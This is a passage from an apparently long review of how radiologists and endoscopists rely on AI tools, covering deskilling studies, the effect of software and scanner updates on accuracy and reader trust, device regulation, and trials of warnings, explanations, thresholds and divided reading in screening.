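Detection also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The two centres with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls, as would be expected if their earlier rates had been high partly by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same, but there were too few to be sure that detection hadn't meaningfully declined.

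In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may redirect their attention when a tool reliably does part of a task. For example, they might watch the screen less closely for polyps and take more care to expose every part of the bowel wall. On this view, the shift becomes dangerous only if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or is unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that trials must test whether the effect is real.

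### Later studies of lost skill

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

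| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, however, the trial does not rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid too little attention to its prompts to become dependent on them.

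The Polish and Norwegian results may both be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may reverse some time after AI is removed, which would fit the recovery of the three radiologists in the lung-nodule study. The Norwegian colonoscopies after removal took place, on average, four to six months later than those with AI, so the trial could have missed a brief decline. It also did not count polyps under 5 mm, and the change in the lung-nodule study was mainly in nodules under 5 mm.

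A Japanese hospital had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, and its doctors worked both with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients and found no decline in detection without AI. This is harder to reconcile with the Polish result, because these doctors also continued to use AI with other patients. But the doctors may have improved for unrelated reasons over the three years, which could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

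Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, read the Japanese data less favourably. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in the equally large group examined with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so prompts were unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. Okumura considers differences between the patients a likelier explanation. If AI does draw attention away from serious growths, doctors could miss more of them even while the overall detection rate stays steady.

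A separate concern is that trainees who learn with AI from the start may never develop the unaided skill. The little evidence available is more encouraging. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after the AI was removed than before they had it, although three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies after the removal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained without it, and found that the first group did better in their later independent work. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could account for the result.

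## What a software update does to accuracy and trust

Readers learn about a program over years of use, but what they learn applies only to the version they used. Manufacturers regularly release new versions, which are usually more accurate on average. However, a reader who knows where the old version tends to fail may then check the new version's output most carefully in the wrong places. A hospital can also change the AI's output by upgrading its imaging machines, even if the software stays the same.

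### How more accurate software can make a reader worse

Suppose that 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, which appears as a mass in 60 of them and as calcifications in 40. The old version of the software marks nearly all the masses but only half of the calcifications. A reader who knows this searches hard for calcifications and finds 80% of those the software leaves unmarked, but searches less carefully for masses and finds only 20% of the unmarked ones. The new version marks more cancers in total because it marks more calcifications, although it marks fewer masses. For simplicity, suppose also that the reader recalls every woman whose cancer the software marks.

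| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Masses marked | 55 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Calcifications marked | 20 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| All cancers marked | 75 | 80 |
| Unmarked masses the reader finds | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| Unmarked calcifications the reader finds | 16 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| All cancers found | 92 | 87 |

With the new version, the reader finds five fewer cancers even though the software marks five more. This harm lasts only until the reader notices the change and starts searching hard for masses instead of calcifications, which raises the total found to 93.

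Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave a name to what this update lacks in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). An update is compatible if the new version stays right where the old one was right, and they measure this as a proportion:

Compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

If the new version in the example still marks 45 of the 55 masses and all 20 of the calcifications that the old one marked, its compatibility is 65/75, or 87%. A different update might mark the same 75 cancers as before plus five of the missed calcifications. It would also mark 80 cancers, but its compatibility would be 100%, and the reader would find 93 cancers without changing any habits. Outside medical imaging, Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate update can make people and software do worse together. They proposed training new versions with an extra penalty for errors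 that the old version did not make.

The argument depends on readers knowing the old version's errors, but they have far more experience with its false prompts than with its misses. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 examinations a year, about 30 of them from women with cancer. If the software flags 5% of healthy women, it produces about 250 false prompts a year. If it misses one cancer in ten, it misses only three a year. An update is therefore more likely to disrupt how readers handle prompts than how they search unmarked images.

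### Two versions of Transpara on the same mammograms

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 examinations from two Norwegian screening centres. Two radiologists had read each examination between 2009 and 2018, and the researchers knew which women had cancer. Version 2.1, available to clinics since December 2024, has a changed architecture and was trained on more varied data. The table shows how many examinations received the top score of 10.

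| Examinations | Total | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 | Gained the top score | Lost the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 737 | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Interval cancers | 200 | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 3,071 | 774 | 963 | not reported | not reported |
| All examinations | 117,709 | 11,963 | 12,605 | not reported | not reported |

By the usual measures, the new version is better. The AUC for cancers found at screening rose from 0.949 to 0.976, and the share of them given the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. If a 10 counts as correct for a woman with cancer, compatibility for these cancers was 98% (631/642).

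Of the 90 interval cancers that had the top score under the old version, only 66 kept it under the new one, a compatibility of 73%. The total barely changed, from 90 to 89, because the new version also gave the top score to 23 cancers that had lacked it. Both radiologists had judged 20 of the 24 examinations that lost the top score normal, so a prompt might have been the only warning. Losing it may still have made little difference, because many interval cancers show no sign at the previous screen and a second look would not have found them. Small changes in scores near the cut-off would also cause some cancers to gain the top score and others to lose it, with no pattern that a reader could learn.

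The 11 cancers that lost the top score after radiologists had found them are more surprising. Both radiologists had rated three of them as at least moderately suspicious. Six of the ten invasive cancers among them were grade 3, the most aggressive grade, compared with about a quarter of all invasive cancers found at screening. Eleven cases are too few to show that the new version is weaker on aggressive tumours. Such cases are also too rare for a radiologist to notice, at one in about 10,700 examinations, or roughly what a radiologist reads in two years.

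The new version also made more of the same mistakes as the radiologists. The number of unnecessarily recalled women with the top score rose by 24%, while the number of all examinations without cancer with that score rose by only about 5%, from 11,231 to 11,827. Version 2.1 therefore seems to respond more strongly to the features that had worried the radiologists, whether or not they were cancer. It would be less useful for helping a radiologist drop a mistaken suspicion.

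Low scores became slightly more reliable. Version 1.7 gave scores of 1 to 7 to 93 women with cancer, and version 2.1 gave them to 77. The number of low scores fell from 32 to 10 among cancers that radiologists had found without AI, but rose from 61 to 67 among interval cancers.

These results matter for MASAI because the trial used the older version, 1.7. Larsen and colleagues, who include MASAI's leader, Kristina Lång, suggest that the newer version might find more cancers than the trial did. Under MASAI's rules, an exam that scores 10 gets a second reader. The update would have added a second reader for 81 of the Norwegian cancers and removed the second reader for 35. It would also have made marks available on 16 cancers found at screening that had scored 7 or less with the old version.

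The likely gain from the extra second readings is small, however. One of the two radiologists had called the examination normal for only 23 of the 58 screen-detected cancers that gained the top score. If a single reader would have missed half of those 23, the second reader would catch about 12 cancers, or 0.1 per 1,000 women, compared with a total gain of 1.4 per 1,000 in MASAI. Better marks might increase the gain, but scoring old images cannot show how readers would respond to those marks.

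The result also comes from one make of mammography machine. Larsen and colleagues did not check where either version placed its marks, although an earlier study of this software found the marks correctly placed on all screen-detected cancers with the top score.

### When the mammography machine changes

In north-east Scotland, the images changed while the AI stayed the same. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer* (2023), de Vries and colleagues tested Mia, the program used in Hungary, on three years of past screening examinations. At the threshold its manufacturer had set in advance on other data, Mia would have recalled 21,929 of 45,444 women (48.3%), compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

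The manufacturer then used a separate set of local examinations to choose a new threshold, which revealed a second problem. The share of women flagged had jumped on four of the five mammography machines, each on a different date. The researchers searched the technical information stored with the images and found that each jump coincided with a software upgrade on that machine.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
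|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by the AI each month | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| Women recalled by the first human reader each month | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The upgrade seems to have changed the images in ways that affected the AI but not the human readers, whose sensitivity and specificity stayed about the same. The manufacturer eventually set two thresholds, 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for later ones.

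With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 298 at the original threshold. Calibration therefore removed about 16,000 flags, but Mia would have flagged 21 fewer cancers. This trade-off is good if a human reader sees every examination, but would be worse if the software worked alone.

No reader saw Mia's output in this study, so its effect on reliance can only be inferred. In the invented programme from the first section, the software flags 54 of the 60 cancers. If it flags 1,000 women in all, about one flag in 19 is correct. If an upgrade raises the total to 3,000, with the same 54 cancers flagged, only about one in 56 is correct. A reader who kept treating flags as before would recall too many women. One who adjusted would learn to dismiss nearly every flag, and would then be too sceptical when the manufacturer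 corrected the threshold.

De Vries and colleagues considered letting clinics adjust the threshold, but doubted that many had enough data or expertise. Even this large programme had too few cancers after the upgrade for the manufacturer to set a stable threshold, so the researchers had to supply 35 more.

### Testing each version on the same cases

Waiting for real outcomes takes years, and a manufacturer may release several versions in that time. *Keeping AI on track* (Taib, James and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster check based on PERFORMS, the scheme British screening readers use to test themselves. The scheme's test sets contain difficult mammograms with known outcomes. The researchers ran two versions of Lunit's program on 600 of these cases and compared the results with those of more than 1,200 human readers.

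The new version's AUC was 0.94 and the old one's 0.93, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was 88.2% for the new version and 87.4% for the old, compared with 79.0% for the human readers. The test would quickly detect a version much worse than the last. It could also measure compatibility without extra testing, since both versions read the same cases. Publishing how many cancers the new version newly detects and newly misses would be more useful to readers than an AUC alone, because Larsen and colleagues' interval cancers show that the total can stay stable while many individual results change.

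A fixed set of test images misses some problems. Old images from other clinics would not have revealed the Scottish problem, which appeared only in images from the upgraded machines. A few hundred cancers are also too few to measure how often a new version stops flagging cancers that the old one flagged, if this happens rarely. If it happened with 1.7% of them, as it did with Transpara among screen-detected cancers, a set with 200 flagged cancers would contain only three or four such cases. Testing the software alone also cannot show whether readers adapt to it.

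Moscow's health service has tested successive versions of AI software for longer than most. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) tracked five versions of the program Celsus. The testers scored each version on 100 examinations, half of them with a suspicious finding.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
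|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | 62% | 84% | 73% |
| 0.15.0 | 68% | 84% | 76% |
| 0.16.0 | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| 0.17.0 | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| 0.18.0 | 85% | 93% | 89% |

Versions 0.16.0 and 0.17.0 were equally accurate but made different errors. Version 0.16.0 missed eight of the 50 abnormal cases and raised seven false alarms, while version 0.17.0 missed four and raised eleven. Version 0.18.0 moved back towards fewer false alarms. A radiologist who had learned to doubt version 0.17.0's flags would have doubted version 0.18.0's too much.

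Part of this change may come from how the versions were tested. For each version, the testers chose the threshold that gave the best combined sensitivity and specificity on the same 100 cases, so the results are probably too high, and the balance between sensitivity and specificity can shift by chance. With 50 abnormal cases, the margin of error for each sensitivity is about ten percentage points. The rise from version 0.14.0 to 0.18.0 is too large to dismiss, but the smaller steps are uncertain.

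Radiologists in Moscow could click to agree or disagree with the program's output. They agreed in 6,661 of 8,406 responses (79%), but the responses came from 33 volunteers and covered little more than 1% of the examinations. Vasilev and colleagues report only the overall figure, so it is unclear whether agreement rose or fell after an update.

A separate monthly review by an expert covers the change to version 0.17.0. The program's score dipped in months 15 and 16 of monitoring. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the dip to a change of expert in month 15, but the developer installed version 0.17.0 in the same month. The new expert may have been stricter, or the new version may have produced output that a radiologist liked less. To tell which, the hospital would have needed to keep the same expert or have both experts score both versions.

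The Moscow team's later study shows why a hospital should not rely on the developer's own figures. *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2026) reports seven tests of another program, Third Opinion, as its developer updated it. Between the fifth and sixth tests, the developer's declared accuracy rose from 91% to 92%, but accuracy on the Moscow cases fell from 85% to 81% and sensitivity fell from 90% to 81%. The next version recovered to 90% accuracy and 88% sensitivity. The fall in the sixth test is within the margin of error for 100 cases, but the 11-point gap between declared and measured accuracy was enough to fail Moscow's acceptance rule. The researchers caution that they cannot attribute the overall improvement to the updates alone, because the images and working methods also changed.

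A Danish study by Skregelid, Ibrahim-Pur and colleagues, published in *AI in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), compared two versions of a program that looks for fractures in X-rays of hands and ankles, and also tested the software's effect on people. It measured the program's accuracy against the original report by a reporting radiographer, a specialist trained to interpret X-rays. According to the abstract, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* reproduces, accuracy on 193 examinations rose from 82.4% with the old version to 93.3% with the new one.

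Radiographers then reconsidered 15 cases in which the AI and the report disagreed, and they revised eight of the reports. The researchers take this as a sign that AI output may influence radiographers' decisions. The revisions also raise doubts about the accuracy figures, which treat the original reports as correct. If the eight revisions were right, the study underestimates the new version's accuracy. If the radiographers merely deferred to the software, some correct reports became wrong. Another scan or later follow-up of the patients could have shown which explanation was right.

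### What device rules require

A regulator normally approves a particular version of a medical device. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes the usual sequence of evaluation, approval and deployment, and raises the question of what happens to performance one year or five years later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves devices in the United States, and a notified body does so in the European Union. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states have authorised to assess devices.

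A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing the updates it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application for each.

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires the notified body to approve changes that could affect an approved device's safety or performance. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a provision closer to the American plan. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes that the manufacturer specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as one.

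Users may not want a software update even when it was planned in advance. University Hospitals in Cleveland used a program that estimates coronary artery calcium, a sign of heart disease risk, from chest CT scans. The vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 under an FDA change control plan. In *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*, Carey reports what a hospital team found when it ran both versions on the scans of 110 patients.

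The new version detected eight of ten stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, whereas the old version detected none. But in patients without stents, its average calcium score was 289, compared with 453 for the old version, and 18 patients moved from the moderate risk category to the minimal one. Radiologists preferred the old version in most cases, and the research fellow Syed Muhammad Awais Bukhari said they were not relying on the new one. The hospital could not simply switch back and was still discussing the problem with the vendor.

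Bukhari described the new scores as underestimates, but the comparison was with the old version's scores rather than an independent measurement of calcium. The old scores could have been too high, in which case radiologists might have preferred them because they were familiar rather than accurate. This matters for patients because doctors may use the score to decide on treatment.

This case also shows the limits of judging an update by the manufacturer's stated purpose. The vendor promised better stent detection and delivered it. This version would have passed under a change control plan that set a target for stent detection but no limit on changes to existing scores. A compatibility requirement would have to specify which old results the new version must preserve, and regulators would not want it to preserve errors.

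The manufacturer of the AI had changed nothing in the Scottish case, so an American change control plan or a European reassessment might not have caught the problem. Hospitals therefore have to watch for such problems themselves. In Britain, regulations in force since October 2024 require providers to keep a list of software that helps interpret X-ray and other ionising-radiation images, with the current version and the year they installed it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) advises hospitals to monitor performance closely after any change to the AI or the scanner, and to ask suppliers whether they retest the software after such changes.

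The College also advises tracking how often radiologists and the AI disagree. In its example, a review would be triggered if the disagreement rate for a tool that detects collapsed lungs rose from 3% to 8% over two audits. Tracking disagreement would catch a faulty update only if radiologists recognised the AI's errors instead of following them. An audit that compares the AI with biopsies or later scans avoids this problem but takes longer.

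### Whether trust follows an improvement

A better version of the software brings little benefit if readers have already given up on it. Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues interviewed staff at a public hospital in Brisbane about a commercial chest CT program (*Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, 2026). They held 16 interviews in the year before it arrived, 9 during the eight-week rollout and 18 in the year after.

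Before the rollout, staff were curious and hoped the program would save time. Once they had it, they complained of false alarms and too many extra images. One radiologist described how it had marked faeces in the bowel, and another compared it to a trainee "with clever ideas, but they're all wrong". Some stopped looking at the output. Others made limited use of it, checking its marks after doing their own search or writing the report.

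Naicker and colleagues conclude that initial mistrust persisted even after performance improved, and that trust is easier to lose than to regain. This is plausible, but their interviews only partly support it. Staff were still reporting problems with accuracy, speed and reliability after the rollout, so some of the mistrust may have been a fair judgement of the program at the time. The researchers had no measurements of its accuracy or records of its use. Staff also moved on often, so the researchers interviewed mostly different people at each stage and could not follow most individuals' opinions over time.

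Naicker and colleagues identified about 6.1 barriers to using the program per interview during the rollout and 4.6 afterwards. The total rose from 55 to 82 because they held twice as many interviews in the later period. Factors that helped people use the program rose slightly, from 1.6 to 1.8 per interview. On this rough measure, opinions were improving slowly.

Radiologists say they want to know how their software changes. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, surveyed the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging in late 2021, and 47 replied. Of those, 53% said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, and 38% were uncertain. When asked what information would help them decide how far to trust a system, 83% chose information about how it continues to learn after clinics start using it, more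 than chose any other kind. Only 36% chose information about the underlying code.

Nearly two-thirds (64%) also said that they would trust a system more if it learned from radiologists' own assessments. But a program that keeps learning also keeps changing, so the errors readers expect may disappear and new ones may appear. If it learns from the radiologists who use it, it may also copy their mistakes, and Transpara's newer version seems to have come closer to doing this. The respondents were mostly imagining such a system, since almost half had never used AI in their work.

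Neither the interviews nor the survey measured reliance. The Cleveland radiologists said they had stopped relying on the new version, but nobody counted how often they accepted its scores before and after the update. The Danish study counted revised reports after only one version. So the harm in the worked example, where better software leads to worse reading, remains a prediction for radiology.

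A hospital could test the prediction by running the old version in the background after an update, with its output hidden. Researchers could then find the examinations on which the two versions disagree and see whether readers treat the new version's flags as they treated the old one's. If readers were still relying on old habits, they would do worst on these examinations in the first weeks and improve with experience.

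Such a study could measure false prompts quickly, because the software flags many healthy women every day, but measuring missed cancers would take longer. In the Norwegian data, 116 women with cancer received the top score from one version of Transpara but not the other, or about one in every 1,000 examinations. A programme that screened 50,000 women a year would need two years to collect 100 such cases, and by then the manufacturer might well have released another version.

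## Whether display, training or division of work can correct reliance

Hospitals can try to stop clinicians from following AI prompts too readily, or ignoring good ones, through warnings, training or a different display. They can also accept these habits and limit the resulting errors by deciding who sees the AI output and when. Agarwal and colleagues favour dividing cases between radiologists and software unless training or experience can correct the radiologists' mistakes.

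### Warning readers that the software makes mistakes

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested warnings on university participants with no medical training. After a short lesson, participants looked for tumours the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms, while red boxes marked possible cancers. Each of three experiments had 40 participants, half of whom read an encouraging message about the boxes and half a warning.

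A mild warning that incorrect use of the boxes was likely to make people miss a cancer had no measurable effect. The next experiment used a much blunter warning. One group read that the boxes were often incorrect and that they should ignore them, while the other read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. Of the 100 cancers, 60 had a box in the right place, 20 had one only in the wrong place and 20 had none. The warned group missed fewer of the cancers with a misplaced box and raised fewer false alarms about healthy images with a box. They missed no more of the correctly marked cancers than the other group, apparently because they could not fully ignore the boxes.

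The strong warning made no difference to detection of the 20 cancers without a box. This limitation is serious because unmarked cancers showed the largest loss in the London experiment with older software. Kunar and Watson reduced the share of images with cancer from 50% to 10%, which is more than ten times the share in screening. At 10%, the warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses of any kind.

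Even the successful result is uncertain, because no group worked without a message. The groups may have differed only because the encouragement made one of them careless. The warning does not seem to have made people search for longer, since the warned group spent an average of 1.6 seconds on each image and the encouraged group 1.7 seconds. Both groups were much faster than the radiologists in the eye-tracking experiments, who took about 30 seconds.

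A strong warning might therefore reduce unnecessary recalls caused by false prompts, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent missed cancers in screening. A radiologist who responded by ignoring the software would also lose its benefits.

### Replacing marks with a message

A mark on the image draws the eye and can cover part of the breast. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) put a message beside the image instead. Their 152 participants, again non-experts from a university, each read 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

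Two groups saw a message only on flagged images, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other two saw a message on every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on images the software had not flagged.

Removing the marks did not eliminate reliance on the software. Overall, participants missed more unflagged cancers than flagged ones, and they raised more false alarms about healthy images that the software had flagged than about those it had not. The difference in misses was larger when every image had a message, which suggests that being told an image is normal reassures people more than seeing no message does. This is a reason to prefer PRAIM's "safety net" alert to its "normal" tag.

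Participants who saw "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers overall. Recall rates ranged from 15.5% to 16.9% across the four groups and did not differ significantly.

The effect of the wording is harder to interpret. "Present" produced a larger gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers than "likely" did, and Patterson and Kunar treat this gap as a measure of over-reliance. But a message that helps people find flagged cancers will widen the gap even if it doesn't make them miss more of the others. A comparison group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from finding more flagged cancers and how much from missing more unflagged ones. The experiments also had no group with marks on the image, so they cannot show that a message works better than marks.

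Patterson and Kunar expect similar results in radiologists because earlier research found that experts and novices search in similar ways. The effect may well run in the same direction, since the experienced Nottingham readers also missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them, but its size will probably differ. Patterson and Kunar's participants had learned to recognise a cancer in a short practice session, so they had better reason than a radiologist to defer to the software. They also saw one image at a time, with no earlier mammograms for comparison.

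The experiments are most useful for choosing which displays to test on radiologists. Removing all-clear messages might reduce missed cancers, but it would also remove reassurance that can save time and prevent unnecessary recalls.

### Tutorials and explanations

Training might reduce both over-reliance and neglect if it teaches readers where the software tends to fail. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, tested this with 20 doctors from seven Dutch hospitals, including 16 radiologists and three residents. The doctors used AI to assess lung nodules on CT scans. All first took a tutorial with three example scans that showed the software's strengths, false alarms and misses. Half also answered questions about what they had learned and received feedback.

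The average score on an 11-question test about what the software could do rose from 5.7 to 8.6, with no significant difference between the two tutorials. Using the software on seven more scans did not raise the score further, so a tutorial may teach things that brief experience does not.

The doctors read each of these seven scans unaided and then saw the AI output. For half of the doctors, the output included an "explanation" that listed each nodule's size, density, edges and location. In 140 assessments, the doctors changed their nodule count 27 times, their estimate of the chance of cancer 32 times and their follow-up advice 12 times. Neither the type of tutorial nor the explanation significantly affected how often they made changes.

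Trust fell among the doctors who saw explanations but not among the others. Some of them had noticed that the software gave different cancer probabilities to nodules with the same listed features. However, the doctors did not know that two radiologists had written the explanations, and the listed features did not show how the software had reached its result. The experiment shows that an explanation can expose apparent inconsistencies, but not that explanations of how the software actually works would lower trust.

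The doctors corrected 7 of their 46 wrong follow-up recommendations and made only 1 of the 94 right ones wrong. But every patient in the test had cancer, so becoming more suspicious was usually the right response. With a realistic mix of patients, the same tendency could lead to unnecessary scans.

Every group received a tutorial, so Ewals and colleagues could not test whether training changes reliance at all. With 20 doctors, they could also have missed a moderate difference between the tutorials. There is fairly good evidence that tutorials improve knowledge, but no evidence here that the knowledge leads to better use of prompts. The knowledge may also become outdated at the next software update.

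Heatmaps, another common form of explanation, colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the software's result. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed them to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers who were looking for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first judged the images without AI feedback, then saw the heatmap, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The software had performed well on earlier test images, but its diagnosis was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment.

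| Examinations and participants | Correct before AI | Correct after heatmap | Correct after diagnosis and confidence figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, students | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| AI right, radiographers | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The heatmap did not appear to protect people from the software's mistakes. On examinations with an abnormality, it lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%, averaged across the two groups. The AI's diagnosis then raised accuracy to 72.4%, but when the AI was wrong, its diagnosis lowered accuracy a little further, especially among students.

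Average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups, from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers, although some participants left before giving a final rating. The fall was a sensible response to software that was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations. But participants' answers still moved towards the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong, so lower trust did not prevent over-reliance.

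A confidence figure can help only if it reflects how often the software is right. On one examination, the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. Rainey and colleagues never showed the diagnosis without the figure, so the figure's separate effect is unknown.

The results are also harder to interpret because everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis and looked at the images again in between. About 43% of participants used a mobile phone, and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation. The experiment is a good reason to test heatmaps before adding them to clinical software, but it is weak evidence of how much harm they would do there.

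### The cost of fewer AI misses

Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to choose thresholds that minimise AI misses, because the readers in their study could dismiss false prompts. In the invented programme from the first section, the software flags 54 of 60 cancers and 5% of the 9,940 healthy women. Suppose a lower threshold raises these figures to 57 cancers and 10% of healthy women. Suppose also that a reader finds 85% of flagged cancers and 39% of unflagged ones (the Nottingham median with AI).

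| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 54 | 57 |
| Healthy women flagged | 497 | 994 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Cancers among unflagged women | 1 in 1,575 | 1 in 2,983 |
| Cancers the reader finds | 48.2 | 49.6 |

The reader finds 1.4 more cancers. If the reader wrongly acts on 2% of the additional false prompts, about ten more healthy women have tests, or seven for each extra cancer found. If the reader acts on 5%, 18 more healthy women have tests for each extra cancer found.

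The calculation assumes that readers do not change their habits, but the lower threshold gives them reason to. Nearly 19 flags in 20 are now false, so readers may dismiss more flags, including some correct ones. If detection of flagged cancers fell by about two and a half percentage points, the gain would disappear. The AI also misses fewer cancers at the lower threshold, so readers may search unflagged examinations less carefully and be less likely to catch each cancer it does miss.

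More prompts can also slow reading. The Nottingham readers took nine seconds longer on cases with four or more marks than on those with none. If each additional false prompt lengthened reading by nine seconds, the lower threshold would add about 75 minutes of work per 10,000 women. This estimate is probably too high, because most flagged examinations would have fewer marks. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a reading test in which reading times averaged 149 seconds with AI and 146 without it.

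The evidence on thresholds is mostly indirect. The Nottingham readers used only one threshold, so their results cannot show how reliance would change at another. Researchers could test this by giving readers the same images with prompts set at two thresholds, for long enough to learn how often the prompts are right.

### Recording an unaided opinion first

If a reader searches the whole image before seeing any AI output, a missing mark cannot cause them to skip an area. Kunar and Watson cite an earlier laboratory experiment by Kunar in which people missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after a first look at the image than when they appeared with it.

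This protects the search but not the decision that follows. Radiologists in Pesapane's experiment often abandoned a correct first opinion after seeing a wrong AI recommendation, and the Italian radiologists who used older software dropped many correct suspicions that the software had not marked.

A stricter rule would forbid readers to withdraw a recall because the software had flagged nothing. *GEMINI*, a British programme described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), went further by hiding the AI's result from all the readers who made the first decision. Two readers interpreted every mammogram, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI's result favoured recall, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked.

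Under this arrangement, an AI miss cannot make readers drop a cancer they would have recalled. The senior readers were instructed to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with clearly suspicious findings, which may also have made them less likely to ignore correct prompts. However, the AI can only add recalls, so it cannot help a reader drop a mistaken suspicion, and the extra reviews take time.

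Recording a first opinion takes time even without an extra panel. If it added five seconds to each examination, a programme would need about 14 more hours of reading per 10,000 women. Readers also could not use the AI score to decide how carefully to look, as they could in MASAI, and those who have committed to an answer may be slower to accept a correct prompt. The case for letting readers search the images before they see the AI output is reasonable but depends mainly on small experiments, and the delay does little to stop readers from deferring to the AI once they see it.

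### Comparing ways to divide the work

Australian researchers used past screening results to simulate what would happen if AI took over different parts of the reading. They analysed 149,105 examinations from the state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. They used their own program as the AI reader. The table shows their results, assuming that seeing AI output does not influence anyone.

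| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing double reading | 79.8% | 96.0% | None |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | No human readings |
| AI replaces one of the first two readers | 82.3% | 96.3% | 48% fewer |
| AI decides the clearest cases, people read the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% | 81% fewer |
| AI sends low-scoring cases to one reader and the rest to double reading | 77.2% | 95.7% | 46% fewer |

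Replacing one reader with AI found 33 more cancers than existing practice and led to 354 fewer unnecessary recalls. Letting the AI decide the clearest cases alone found 25 more cancers and avoided 779 unnecessary recalls, but nobody would check those decisions.

The researchers then let readers change up to half of the decisions on which they disagreed with the AI. Readers gave way only when the AI was right in one version, and only when it was wrong in another. In a third, which the researchers call automation bias, readers gave way equally often whether the AI was right or wrong.

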